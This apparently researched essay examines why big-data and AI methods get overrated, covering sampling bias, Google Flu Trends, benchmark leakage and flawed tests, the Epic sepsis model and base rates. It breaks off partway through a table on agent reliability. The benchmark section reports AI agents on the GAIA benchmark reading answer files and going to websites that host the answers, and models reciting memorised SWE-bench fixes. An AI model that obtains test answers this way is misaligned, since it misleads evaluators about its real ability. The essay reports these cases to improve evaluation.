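# Overrating the Validity of Big-Data and AI Methods, and Whether Large-Scale Mistakes Are Inevitable

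## The claim that large mistakes are inevitable, and the terms it uses

Banks, hospitals and governments increasingly use large computational systems to make routine judgments. Some are statistical models fitted to very large datasets, and others are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn their behaviour from data. Such systems can be right nearly all the time, but some researchers argue that with enough use they are bound to make a few very large mistakes. These researchers add that people trust the systems more than their record warrants, and so do little to prepare for such mistakes.

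If a fraud-screening system judges 99.9% of card payments correctly, it will get a million wrong in a billion. Most of those mistakes are a nuisance, such as a declined card at a petrol station. The dispute is over whether at least one mistake among that million, or the next few million, must do serious damage, and whether anyone could have found it beforehand.

### Terms

The imaginary payment screener is enough to separate six words that people often run together.

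*Big data* means very large datasets, usually collected for a purpose other than the one they now serve. Banks, for example, keep card records to settle accounts but also use them to detect fraud. *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (Helbing, 2015) gives the four usual characteristics of such data: volume (their size), velocity (the need to evaluate them in real time), variety (their mixed and unstructured form), and veracity. Veracity refers to their quality, since the data are probably incomplete and unrepresentative, and they contain errors. Older data mining used datasets that experts had carefully collected and curated, but today's datasets are too large for that.

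*Accuracy* is the average share of correct outputs on a given set of cases. The screener's 99.9% is its accuracy on the specific billion payments used to calculate it. *Reliability* is how consistently and predictably a system performs in use, including how bounded its failures are. *Validity* is the degree to which a conclusion or score is right about what it is meant to describe.

A system can be accurate and still unreliable. Suppose the screener makes almost no mistakes for eleven months. One morning in December, a supermarket chain changes the format of its transaction codes, and the screener declines every payment at the chain until the evening, a million in all. Its accuracy for the year is still 99.9%, but a shop manager who had prepared for one wrongly declined payment in a thousand would not be ready for a day when nearly all of them were declined.

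Suppose instead that the screener gives the same payment the same score on any day and at any shop, but its developers trained it on payments that past investigators had marked as fraudulent, and those investigators mostly looked at foreign cards. The score then measures how closely a payment resembles the ones investigators tended to pick out. It is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of fraud. Testing the screener against the same investigators' labels will not expose the problem, and neither will adding another billion payments with the same kind of label.

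Extra data can even make matters worse by increasing confidence in a wrong estimate. The philosophers of science Canali and Ratti, in *Between quantity and quality*, discuss this as the "Big Data paradox" and quote the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's summary, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". As a study grows, the margin of error around its estimate shrinks. If the estimate is biased, a narrow margin is more likely to miss the true value than a wide one.

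The remaining terms are *failure rate*, the probability of failure per use, per hour or per mile, and *severity*, the amount of harm a failure does. Accuracy counts every error equally, so it doesn't measure severity. Suppose 999,999 of the screener's million mistakes are wrongly declined payments that cost $5 each, about $5 million in total, and the other is a fraudulent transfer that empties a $100 million pension fund. That one mistake accounts for about 95% of the harm, but catching it would have raised the screener's accuracy only from 99.9% to 99.9000001%.

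### Where the claim comes from

The argument began as a reply to a 2008 essay by Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*. Anderson announced "the end of theory" and declared that the flood of data had made the scientific method obsolete. In Helbing's summary of the thesis, enough data would allow machine learning (algorithms that find patterns by themselves) to reach the right conclusions. Canali and Ratti group Anderson with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, who also expected theory to play a smaller role and powerful correlations to be preferred to causal explanation.

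Canali and Ratti report that philosophers of science have largely rebutted such claims over the past decade, in part by looking at what scientists do with large datasets. The data carry theoretical assumptions from the start, and researchers still use them to build arguments about causes and mechanisms. *When we can trust computers (and when we can't)* adds that people have to choose the data that go into a machine learning system, and frequently do so without first trying to understand the structure of what they want to predict. The result then reflects the limits and biases of its makers.

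Weaker versions of Anderson's thesis still have defenders, though. Canali and Ratti identify a background assumption in cancer genomics and precision medicine that more data means better science. They also take seriously a defence of it by the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch, who argues that evidence grows stronger with the variety of circumstances the data cover, more than with the number of cases. In *The Pulse of the Planet*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Cukier (2025) tells economists that they still see the economy through a "small data" lens and need a new mindset for sources that are more varied, frequent and fine-grained. His position is reasonable and far more modest than the end of theory. Anyone arguing that people overrate big data has to address Pietsch and the later Cukier, since Anderson's thesis is the easiest to refute.

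The most relevant reply comes from Helbing, a complexity scientist at ETH Zurich. Part of it concerns trust. He writes that people often take the results of big-data analysis as objective, although belief in its effectiveness sometimes rests more on faith than on facts. He adds that analysts put little effort into curating and calibrating the data, and that the patterns they find may not reflect causal relationships. One of his examples is Google Flu Trends, a showpiece of the field that turned out to predict poorly. He proposes that those who share Anderson's view test it by giving a universal learning algorithm masses of experimental physics data and seeing whether it discovers the laws of nature without human knowledge. This test is very demanding, and a fraud screener could fail it and still be good at screening for fraud. Helbing grants that learning algorithms have had great success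 in everyday tasks that don't require understanding causes.

Helbing uses a thought experiment to show that a machine with more information than any human can still be wrong. Two identical superintelligent machines in different places receive different information, so they have different learning histories and sometimes reach different conclusions. Where those conclusions conflict, at least one machine is wrong. Helbing thinks the greatest problem is the temptation to use such powerful tools to shape society at large, because they would also make mistakes, and the damage might be much larger than people are used to, "even disastrous". He also worries that whoever sets an optimising system's goal will sometimes choose badly, and that the harm may take years to show. If everybody has adopted the same goal, the outcome could be a disaster.

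The evidence for this is thin in places. Helbing's essay is a broad warning that also covers surveillance, cybercrime and manipulative advertising, and it relies mainly on general properties of complex systems, with little measurement of how often particular systems fail. Its most interesting result, from Helbing's work with a colleague, is that even a method that correctly predicts 96% of individual decisions may get the collective outcome wrong, because small variations can push an unstable system into a different state. If that holds, high accuracy on individual cases is weak evidence that a conclusion about a society or a market is valid. Helbing acknowledges that this applies only to unstable systems.

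Eleven years later, Mahajan and Helbing (2026) restated the case in *Revisiting big data optimism*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, with less emphasis on superintelligence. Their abstract discusses algorithms already used in science and public policy. They name bias, measurement error and over-reliance on prediction as persistent problems that can produce unfair and opaque outcomes, especially where automated decisions replace human judgment. In an earlier abstract they had asked only for "a more balanced approach" to big data. In the published one they call for a fundamental reorientation, away from short-term optimisation and towards "systemic resilience" and public participation in oversight. The change matters because resilience is worth building mainly if one expects failures.

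### The argument in four premises

Helbing scatters the steps over many pages. In order, and in a form that one can test piece by piece, they come to this:

1. Large datasets and high scores are weaker evidence than people take them to be, so trust exceeds reliability.
2. Error rates stay above zero while the number of uses is very large.
3. Some errors are large.
4. Testing cannot rule the large errors out.

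Therefore people should expect large mistakes and plan for them.

We can't judge whether large mistakes are inevitable without defining "inevitable." Let *q* be the chance that a single use produces a large mistake and *n* the number of uses. If the uses fail independently, the chance of at least one large mistake is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is one in a billion, that chance is about 63% after a billion uses and above 99.99% after ten billion. A large mistake is therefore inevitable in the sense that its probability approaches certainty as use grows, but we can't tell from the formula when one will happen.

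It also assumes that *q* stays constant. If engineers make large mistakes ten times rarer whenever use grows tenfold, the chance of at least one stays near 63% instead of approaching certainty. If they improve faster than that, the chance falls. Large mistakes are therefore inevitable only if their rate is above zero and does not fall as fast as use grows. Whether that holds is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between aircraft, payment systems and chatbots.

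Whether some errors are large depends first on what the system controls. A screener that cannot approve any payment above $100 cannot cause a large loss in one transaction, although small losses could add up to one if the same fault repeats. Without such a cap, there is a statistical reason to expect large errors. *When we can trust computers (and when we can't)* notes that big-data practitioners often miss that the parts of complex systems are strongly correlated, so these systems do not generally follow Gaussian statistics. Under the Gaussian bell curve, extreme events are so rare that they can almost be ignored. An analyst who assumes that curve where it does not apply can badly underestimate the largest errors, even after measuring the ordinary ones precisely.

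Helbing makes two points about testing. First, programmers create only part of a learning system, so it may behave in ways that nobody has tested. Second, even when engineers have written every component line by line and tested it thoroughly, the components can interact in unexpected ways, as when a car full of sophisticated electronics suddenly stops working. The sociologist Charles Perrow made a similar case about complex industrial systems, calling such failures "normal accidents". Both points show that testing is incomplete, which few engineers would deny, but the argument that large mistakes are inevitable requires the stronger claim that no practical amount of testing can show *q* to be low enough for the number of future uses.

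The premise about trust differs from the others because large mistakes could happen even if everybody were suspicious of the screener. Misplaced trust explains why people fail to prepare for them. It can also make the mistakes more harmful, since an organisation that trusts a system gives it more to do and removes the staff who used to check it. Rieder, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, calls this attitude "blind data trust". Experiments are needed to find out how common it is and whether it is more common with the systems that least deserve trust.

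### Compared with what?

None of the four premises implies that these systems do worse than the people or methods they replace. Suppose human clerks would get 99% of the payments right. Over a billion payments, they would make ten million mistakes, ten times as many as the screener. Replacing them with the screener is a clear improvement, but it still leaves a million mistakes. Helbing accepts that learning systems will sometimes err even where they outperform humans, and he does not want to stop the spread of digital technology. Showing that AI beats the average clerk or doctor therefore does not refute the argument. The argument is also not a reason to bring back the clerks, who can cause disasters too.

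Helbing asks that the benefits of automated systems outweigh their mistakes, and that the possible damage be small or rare enough for society to accept, with no large-scale threat to critical infrastructure or the economy. A system can easily meet the first condition and still fail the second. For example, a payment screener might save banks a billion dollars a year, but a single failure could stop every card in the country from working.

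## Why more data does not make a conclusion more valid

The argument's first premise is that large datasets are weaker evidence than people think. An estimate can be wrong in two ways, and more data reduces only one of them. *Random error* comes from which cases happen to land in the sample. It shrinks as the sample grows because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. *Bias* pushes the estimate in the same direction every time, so it doesn't cancel out as more data is added.

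Suppose a bank wants to know what share of its customers have ever lost money to fraud. The true figure is 10%, but the bank asks only through its phone app, and among app users the figure is 6%. If it asks 100 of them and 6 say yes, the margin of error is nearly 5 points, so the bank reports a range of about 1% to 11%, which contains the true figure. If it asks 10,000 and 600 say yes, the range narrows to about 5.5–6.5% and no longer contains the true figure, which is another example of the Big Data paradox.

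### What a small bias costs

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for this kind of error. When an analyst estimates a population's average from the people in a dataset,

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population in the dataset, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of how much they vary across the population. The term ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the dataset includes them. It is zero if inclusion is unrelated to the answer.

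The derivation starts by giving each member of the population a marker that equals 1 if the dataset includes them and 0 if it doesn't. The error equals the covariance between the marker and the answer, divided by *f*. That covariance is their correlation times their two standard deviations, and the marker's standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing the marker's standard deviation by *f* gives √((1 − *f*)/*f*). The result follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any dataset whose recorded answers are true.

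Meng applies the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. He roughly guesses that all the late polls together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. If the race were tied and 0.95% of Donald Trump's supporters answered a poll, compared with 1.05% of everyone else, ρ would be about −0.005. With *f* at 1%, √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is 9.95, and σ for an evenly split yes-or-no question is 0.5. The size of the error is therefore 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, and the pooled polls would put Trump at 47.5%.

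A random sample of *n* people typically misses by 0.5/√*n*, or 2.5 percentage points when *n* is about 400. The 2.3 million responses are therefore about as accurate as a random sample of 400. An analyst who treated them as a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.07 points, when the correct figure is about 5 points.

This pooled poll is hypothetical, but the correlation is realistic. Meng estimated it by comparing the raw answers in a large online election survey with the actual vote, which he could do only because the election had taken place. Everyone in a dataset has a marker of 1, so the data contain no direct information about how the people left out differ. Pollsters try to compensate by giving more weight to groups that answer less often, and this often helps. But Meng objects that the weights are themselves estimates and are very unlikely to be good enough to bring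 ρ down to the level of a random sample.

That level is extremely low, and it falls as the population grows. For a population of *N* people, random sampling keeps ρ at around 1/√*N*, which was less than 0.0001 for the 2016 electorate. Nothing keeps ρ this low when people choose for themselves whether to answer. If ρ stays fixed as the population grows, the error grows with √*N* relative to the error of a random sample of the same size. Meng found this pattern across US states. On average, the more voters a state had, the further Trump's actual share fell outside the usual confidence interval. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the formula to the 2024 election and makes the same point about sample size. If *f* and ρ stay fixed, the miss grows with √*n* relative to the pollster's reported margin of error.

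The larger dataset is still sometimes the better one. Meng compares a 1% random survey that 60% of people answer with administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The records give the better estimate unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. If they cover only half the population, that limit drops to about 13 times. The limit depends on the share of the population covered, which may be small even in a file with a hundred million rows.

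### The vaccine surveys

During the US vaccination campaign of 2021, three surveys asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses, which gave a known answer to check the surveys against. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the surveys with the CDC count.

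| Survey | Whom it asked | Responses per round | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | A random sample of active Facebook users | About 250,000 | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | People whom the Census Bureau could reach by email or text message | About 75,000 | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | An online panel recruited by mail from random addresses | About 1,000 | 4.2 points |

The Facebook survey missed by 17 points, although the usual formula gives it a margin of error of 0.2. A random sample of nine people would typically miss by about as much, which agrees with the paper's finding that the survey was only as accurate as fewer than ten random responses. The Axios–Ipsos panel missed by 4.2 points, somewhat more than the 3 points normally expected from chance with 1,000 people, so anyone who relied on its stated margin would have been only slightly misled.

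*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar result in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated vaccination by 37% on average, compared with 14% for one with 2,700. The smaller survey did better because it had a better way of choosing people, not because it was smaller. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 German surveys. In 29 of them, the estimated vaccination rate for adults under 60 differed from the official rate by more than chance would explain, and 24 of those 29 estimates were too high.

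In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), designers of the Facebook survey, accept that it overestimated vaccination but explain that they built it to spot sudden local rises in illness, which requires many responses in every county. A constant bias does little harm there because it cancels out when they compare one week with the next. They also tested how well the survey ranked the states by vaccination rate. Even on 27 March 2021, close to its worst date, matching the accuracy of its ranking would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people. By early May its rank correlation with the CDC's figures had reached 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

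I find the ranking result convincing, and it shows that nobody can state the worth of a dataset without saying what it is for.

Their evidence on trends is weaker. They report a high rank correlation over time within each state, but the share of people who have ever had a first dose can only go up. Any survey whose estimate also keeps rising will put the weeks in the right order, however much it exaggerates the rise. In the draft that Reinhart and Tibshirani were answering, Bradley and colleagues had already noted that the two big surveys overstated how fast vaccination was growing.

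### Averages that do not settle

The rule that random error halves whenever the sample grows fourfold assumes that observations don't influence one another and that their variance is finite. Succi and Coveney (2018), in *Big Data*, argue that this rule often fails in complex systems. In a financial market or a turbulent fluid, each event changes the conditions for the next and can make a similar event more likely. This feedback produces extreme values that the bell curve leaves out.

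They illustrate this with human height. A Lorentz distribution looks much like a bell curve near the middle but has far thicker tails. If heights followed one with a centre of 1.75 metres and a width of 10 centimetres, about 3% of people would be taller than 2.75 metres, and half as many would be taller than 3.75 metres. The average of a million observations from such a distribution is exactly as erratic as a single observation.

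Succi and Coveney concede that infinite variance is "a bit far-fetched", since real measurements are finite. Their more practical claim is that statistics that depend heavily on extreme values can need far more data than usual. They estimate that halving the uncertainty in the average of the eighth power of each observation, for example, could take 256 times as much data, instead of four times as much. This is a rule of thumb, and they know of no rigorous test for which systems behave this way. When correlations are weak and soon die out, the ordinary fourfold rule still roughly holds.

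The problem is most serious for anyone estimating harm. An analyst who had seen all of the payment screener's million mistakes except the $100 million one would estimate the average cost of a mistake at $5, and the estimate would look very precise. Adding the $100 million mistake would raise the average to about $105.

### Patterns that arise by chance

Analysts often search big data for patterns among many variables, and adding more variables can create false patterns. They commonly call a correlation statistically significant if unrelated variables would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. If a bank stores 1,000 facts about each customer, from phone model to month of birth, and none has anything to do with fraud, about 50 will still show a statistically significant correlation with it.

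An obvious safeguard is to test those 50 patterns on a new set of customers. About one in twenty will pass again, leaving two or three meaningless patterns that have passed both tests. If the bank stores 100,000 facts, 5,000 will pass the first test and about 250 will pass both. Adding customers makes each coincidental correlation weaker, but it doesn't reduce these numbers, because the threshold fixes the share of coincidences that pass each test at 5%.

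Succi and Coveney cite a proof by Calude and Longo that false correlations multiply much faster than true ones as a dataset grows. The proof doesn't show that a careful analyst must be misled by them. With 100,000 variables, the bank could divide its 5% threshold by 100,000 and then expect most searches to turn up no coincidences. But many real, weak patterns would fail the stricter test too, and the bank would have to know how many patterns its software had tried. The more variables a dataset has, the more its users need outside knowledge to decide which ones are worth testing.

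### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, had several of these problems. The CDC publishes the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to three weeks. Google hoped to estimate the current figure from people's searches. *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, reports that Google compared 50 million common search queries with the CDC's past figures and kept the 45 that matched best. Google then combined these into a single number and fitted a simple linear model to it. Early reports put the accuracy at 97%.

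*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the original version of Google Flu Trends completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the normal flu season. Google's engineers revised it, but the new version overshot the CDC's figures by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in 2012–13 its estimate was more than double the CDC's. From August 2011 it was too high in 100 out of 108 weeks. Even three-week-old CDC data gave a better estimate of current flu.

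Lazer and colleagues blame two things, one of which is how Google searched for matches. Google tested 50 million queries against only 1,152 data points, so it was very likely to find some that matched by coincidence. The engineers had noticed that searches about high school basketball tracked flu, since both peak in winter, and removed them by hand. Lazer and colleagues call the original system "part flu detector, part winter detector", which explains why it missed a pandemic that started in spring.

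The other explanation is that Google kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both changes probably led more people to search for flu whether or not they had it, an early case of distribution shift. The evidence is indirect because Google never published its 45 queries. Lazer and colleagues used a public Google tool to find similar ones, and saw that searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the system's errors. Alarming news coverage in the winter of 2012–13, which others blamed, can't explain errors that began more than a year earlier.

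Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. By then, researchers had shown that the searches contained useful information. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, Preis and Moat (2014) added Google's estimates to a model based on past flu levels and cut the model's error on new data by 16.0% to 52.7%.

*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) went back to individual search queries. Its model, ARGO, combines them with the CDC's earlier reports and refits itself every week to the latest two years of data, so it can drop a query that has stopped being useful. The paper compared several methods over 2009–2015, setting the error from repeating last week's CDC figure at 1. Google Flu Trends had an error of 2.216, a model that used only recent CDC figures 0.957, and ARGO 0.608. Some of ARGO's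 advantage comes from its use of seasonal history, not from the search data.

These were tests on past seasons, and the CDC revises its figures after publishing them, which can make a method tested later look more accurate than it would have been at the time. Yang and colleagues repeated their test with the unrevised figures and found almost no change. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) also used the figures available at the time. Correcting Google's estimates with the previous three weeks of data reduced the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. Google could therefore have avoided the worst failures with information it could have had every week.

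### Where large datasets predict well

In *Twitter* (2014), a follow-up to their article, Lazer and colleagues wrote that the faults of Google Flu Trends are not inherent to big data. The history of the repairs supports their view. Prediction from large datasets tends to work when the process behind the data stays stable and the forecaster quickly finds out whether a prediction was right. Google kept changing its search engine, and its flu model made too little use of the CDC's weekly corrections. ARGO was subject to the same changes, but it used the corrections to adjust its predictions.

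Weather forecasting meets both conditions unusually well. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learned model every day alongside its physics-based one, and reported that the new model outperformed the older one on many measures. The atmosphere is as complex as any system Succi and Coveney have in mind, but its physical laws don't change, forecasts don't affect the weather, and forecasters can check each prediction within days. Instruments also measure the atmosphere all over the world, so the data don't depend on who chooses to take part.

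The model still depends a good deal on theory. It learned from decades of past weather that scientists had reconstructed by combining observations with a physics-based model, so the physics was already in its training data. Even a record that long contains few examples of the most violent storms, so a good average score is weaker evidence that the model predicts those storms well.

Card fraud is harder to predict than weather. Banks get fairly quick feedback, because customers report many stolen payments within weeks, but thieves change their methods once a screener starts to catch them.

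## Why test scores overstate performance in use

Before a bank uses a new fraud screener on live payments, it tests the screener on old ones whose outcome it already knows. AI developers do much the same with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score can mislead if the system has already seen the answers, the test is badly made, real cases differ from test cases, or the thing the system looks for is much rarer in use than in the test. Even a correct score is an average, so it leaves out a good deal about how the system fails.

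### Answers that leak into training

Developers usually train a system on one part of their data and test it on the rest. *Leakage* happens when training gives the system information about the test cases that it would not have in real use. Suppose a thief makes 40 payments with one stolen card, and a bank training a fraud detector splits its payments at random between the two parts. About 20 land in each, so the detector can catch the test payments by matching the card number, which won't help with the next stolen card. Or suppose the data include a field called "account frozen", which staff fill in after they confirm a fraud. That field identifies the frauds in the test, but it is always empty when a live payment arrives.

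Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from across the sciences and found leakage in 294 papers in 17 fields. They used civil war prediction as a case study to show how leakage makes results look too good. By May 2024, the list on their Princeton project website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

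These totals don't show how common leakage is, because they depend on which papers reviewers chose to check. The rates vary widely from one review to another. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), the preprint of the survey, lists pitfalls in 11 of 58 papers in software engineering, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry and all 17 in satellite imaging. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the later total a vast underestimate, since systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the papers sampled. That is plausible, though reviewers may also start with the fields they already suspect. Most of the fields on the list are medical, probably because medical researchers check published work more carefully than researchers in other fields do.

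Language models can also pick up test answers from their training data, which contains huge amounts of public text and may include the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test of coding ability after its release in August 2024, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which must pass tests that the model can't see. But the projects and the fixes written by human programmers are public.

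OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for this, in which GPT-5 questioned three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) over 15 turns per problem to see what they remembered. All three reproduced the human fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini recited the fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed some, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it doesn't report how many points this adds, so readers can't simply subtract the effect from a published score.

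AI agents, which use software tools as well as produce text, can find a test's answers while taking it. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports three flaws in the team's own setup for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require web browsing. One file the agent could access contained the correct answer. The paths of other files included the benchmark's name, which revealed to the agent that it was taking a well-known test. In many cases, the agent went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the answers. The team has since fixed all three flaws.

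### Tests that mark the wrong thing

OpenAI also checked whether the SWE-bench Verified tests were fair. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the tests call a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that gives the function any other name fails.

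A flaw like that makes a model look worse than it is, but combined with leakage it can make the top scores meaningless. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, so a programmer who solved all the others would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests require but the problem description doesn't clearly specify, and roughly the right software version for when that parameter was introduced. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore mean that a model has memorized more of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

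OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best result on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, then used an automated filter to flag 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share may be higher, because the 445 tasks that passed the filter were not reviewed as closely.

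If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 73% by the agents' count of broken tasks or 66% by the engineers'. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 7 to 14 points. Some of these have tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. On others, the model may have guessed what the tests required or memorized it from training data, although OpenAI found much less leakage here than in the older benchmark. OpenAI competes on these scores, so it isn't a neutral judge of them, but here it was correcting its own advice.

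People broadly agree on what success looks like for code, but many benchmarks are meant to measure something vaguer, such as reasoning or harmlessness. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Where a benchmark's creators defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were open to dispute. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% came with some evidence that they measured what they were meant to. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

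One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that can mislead when used to test AI models, even though it is sound for people. The exam doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on it may still struggle with the large, awkward numbers that come up in ordinary calculations.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks that gave unusable rankings, and compared how the others ranked the models. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, their rankings should match each other more closely than they match those of a knowledge benchmark. But the rankings from reasoning and knowledge benchmarks matched across the two groups about as closely as within each group. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusal, often ranked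 the models quite differently.

They also examined BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. Companies often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a new model, so apparent progress on bias may be progress in reasoning.

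Neither pattern proves that the benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that "safety" may cover several unrelated things, in which case weak agreement is to be expected. They also did not correct for general ability. If some models are better at everything, reasoning and knowledge scores will rise together even when each test measures exactly the ability it is named for.

### Hospitals that differ from the test

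A system can pass a fair test and still do badly in use because the cases it meets there are different. This is called *distribution shift*. A well-known example is a model that warned hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early antibiotics can prevent deaths from sepsis. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals, offered them the model. It had developed the model on about 405,000 patient records from three health systems, dating from 2013 to 2015.

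Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert level studied, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis developed. It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

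Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Tuning the alert level lets a hospital trade missed cases for false alarms, but it doesn't change the AUC. Part of the gap probably exists because Epic defined sepsis using billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. If so, the model was trained to predict something slightly different from what doctors wanted to know.

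Patients can also change after a hospital installs a model. In a second 2021 paper, Wong and other colleagues counted the model's alerts in 24 hospitals during the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, presumably because severe COVID-19 looks a lot like sepsis.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The new version also relied less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed why that matters when they retested the original model at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Its AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score from a patient's stay, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also removed scores from after doctors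 had ordered a blood culture, the model did about as well as a coin toss. Much of its apparent skill came from signs that doctors were already worried. This is a form of leakage, and it makes the predictions of little use to those doctors.

### Searching for something rare

Sepsis developed in about 7% of the Michigan stays. When the target is much rarer than that, even an excellent test produces mostly false alarms.

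Suppose a border agency uses face recognition to screen 10 million travellers, 100 of whom are on a wanted list. The system has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, meaning that it flags 99% of the wanted people and clears 99% of everyone else. It flags 99 of the 100 wanted people, but also 1% of the other 9,999,900 travellers, or about 100,000 people. Only about one in a thousand flagged travellers is wanted.

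If the developer had tested the same system on 5,000 wanted people and 5,000 others, 99% of its alarms would have been correct. Most of its alarms at the border are wrong only because wanted people make up a far smaller share of the crowd there. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because a system that never flagged anybody would be 99.999% accurate, compared with 99% for this one. For half of the alarms to be correct, the agency would need a system that wrongly flags only about one in 100,000 innocent travellers.

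If the agency gives everyone flagged a second, equally accurate test, about 98 wanted people and 1,000 innocent ones remain, and a third test cuts the innocent to about ten. But this works only if the tests make their mistakes independently, and all three may well flag an innocent man who looks like a fugitive.

The harm from the false alarms depends on what happens to the people flagged. A hundred thousand second glances at a passport over a year may be justified by 99 arrests, but a hundred thousand detentions would not be.

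### What an average leaves out

Even if an airline avoids all these problems and knows that its customer-service agent handles 80% of requests correctly, it still doesn't know whether the agent always fails on the same 20% of requests or has a 20% chance of failing on any request. In the first case, the airline can send those requests to its staff. In the second, two customers with identical claims may get different answers, and no request is safe to leave to the agent.

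In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve measures.

| Dimension | What it means | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | They ran every task five times and compared results, actions and costs |
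| Robustness | Small changes and faults don't throw the agent off | They reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random |
| Predictability | The agent's confidence shows when it is likely to fail | They asked it for a confidence score after each task |
| Safety | The agent breaks few rules, and any harm is limited | They had a language model look for violations and grade them |

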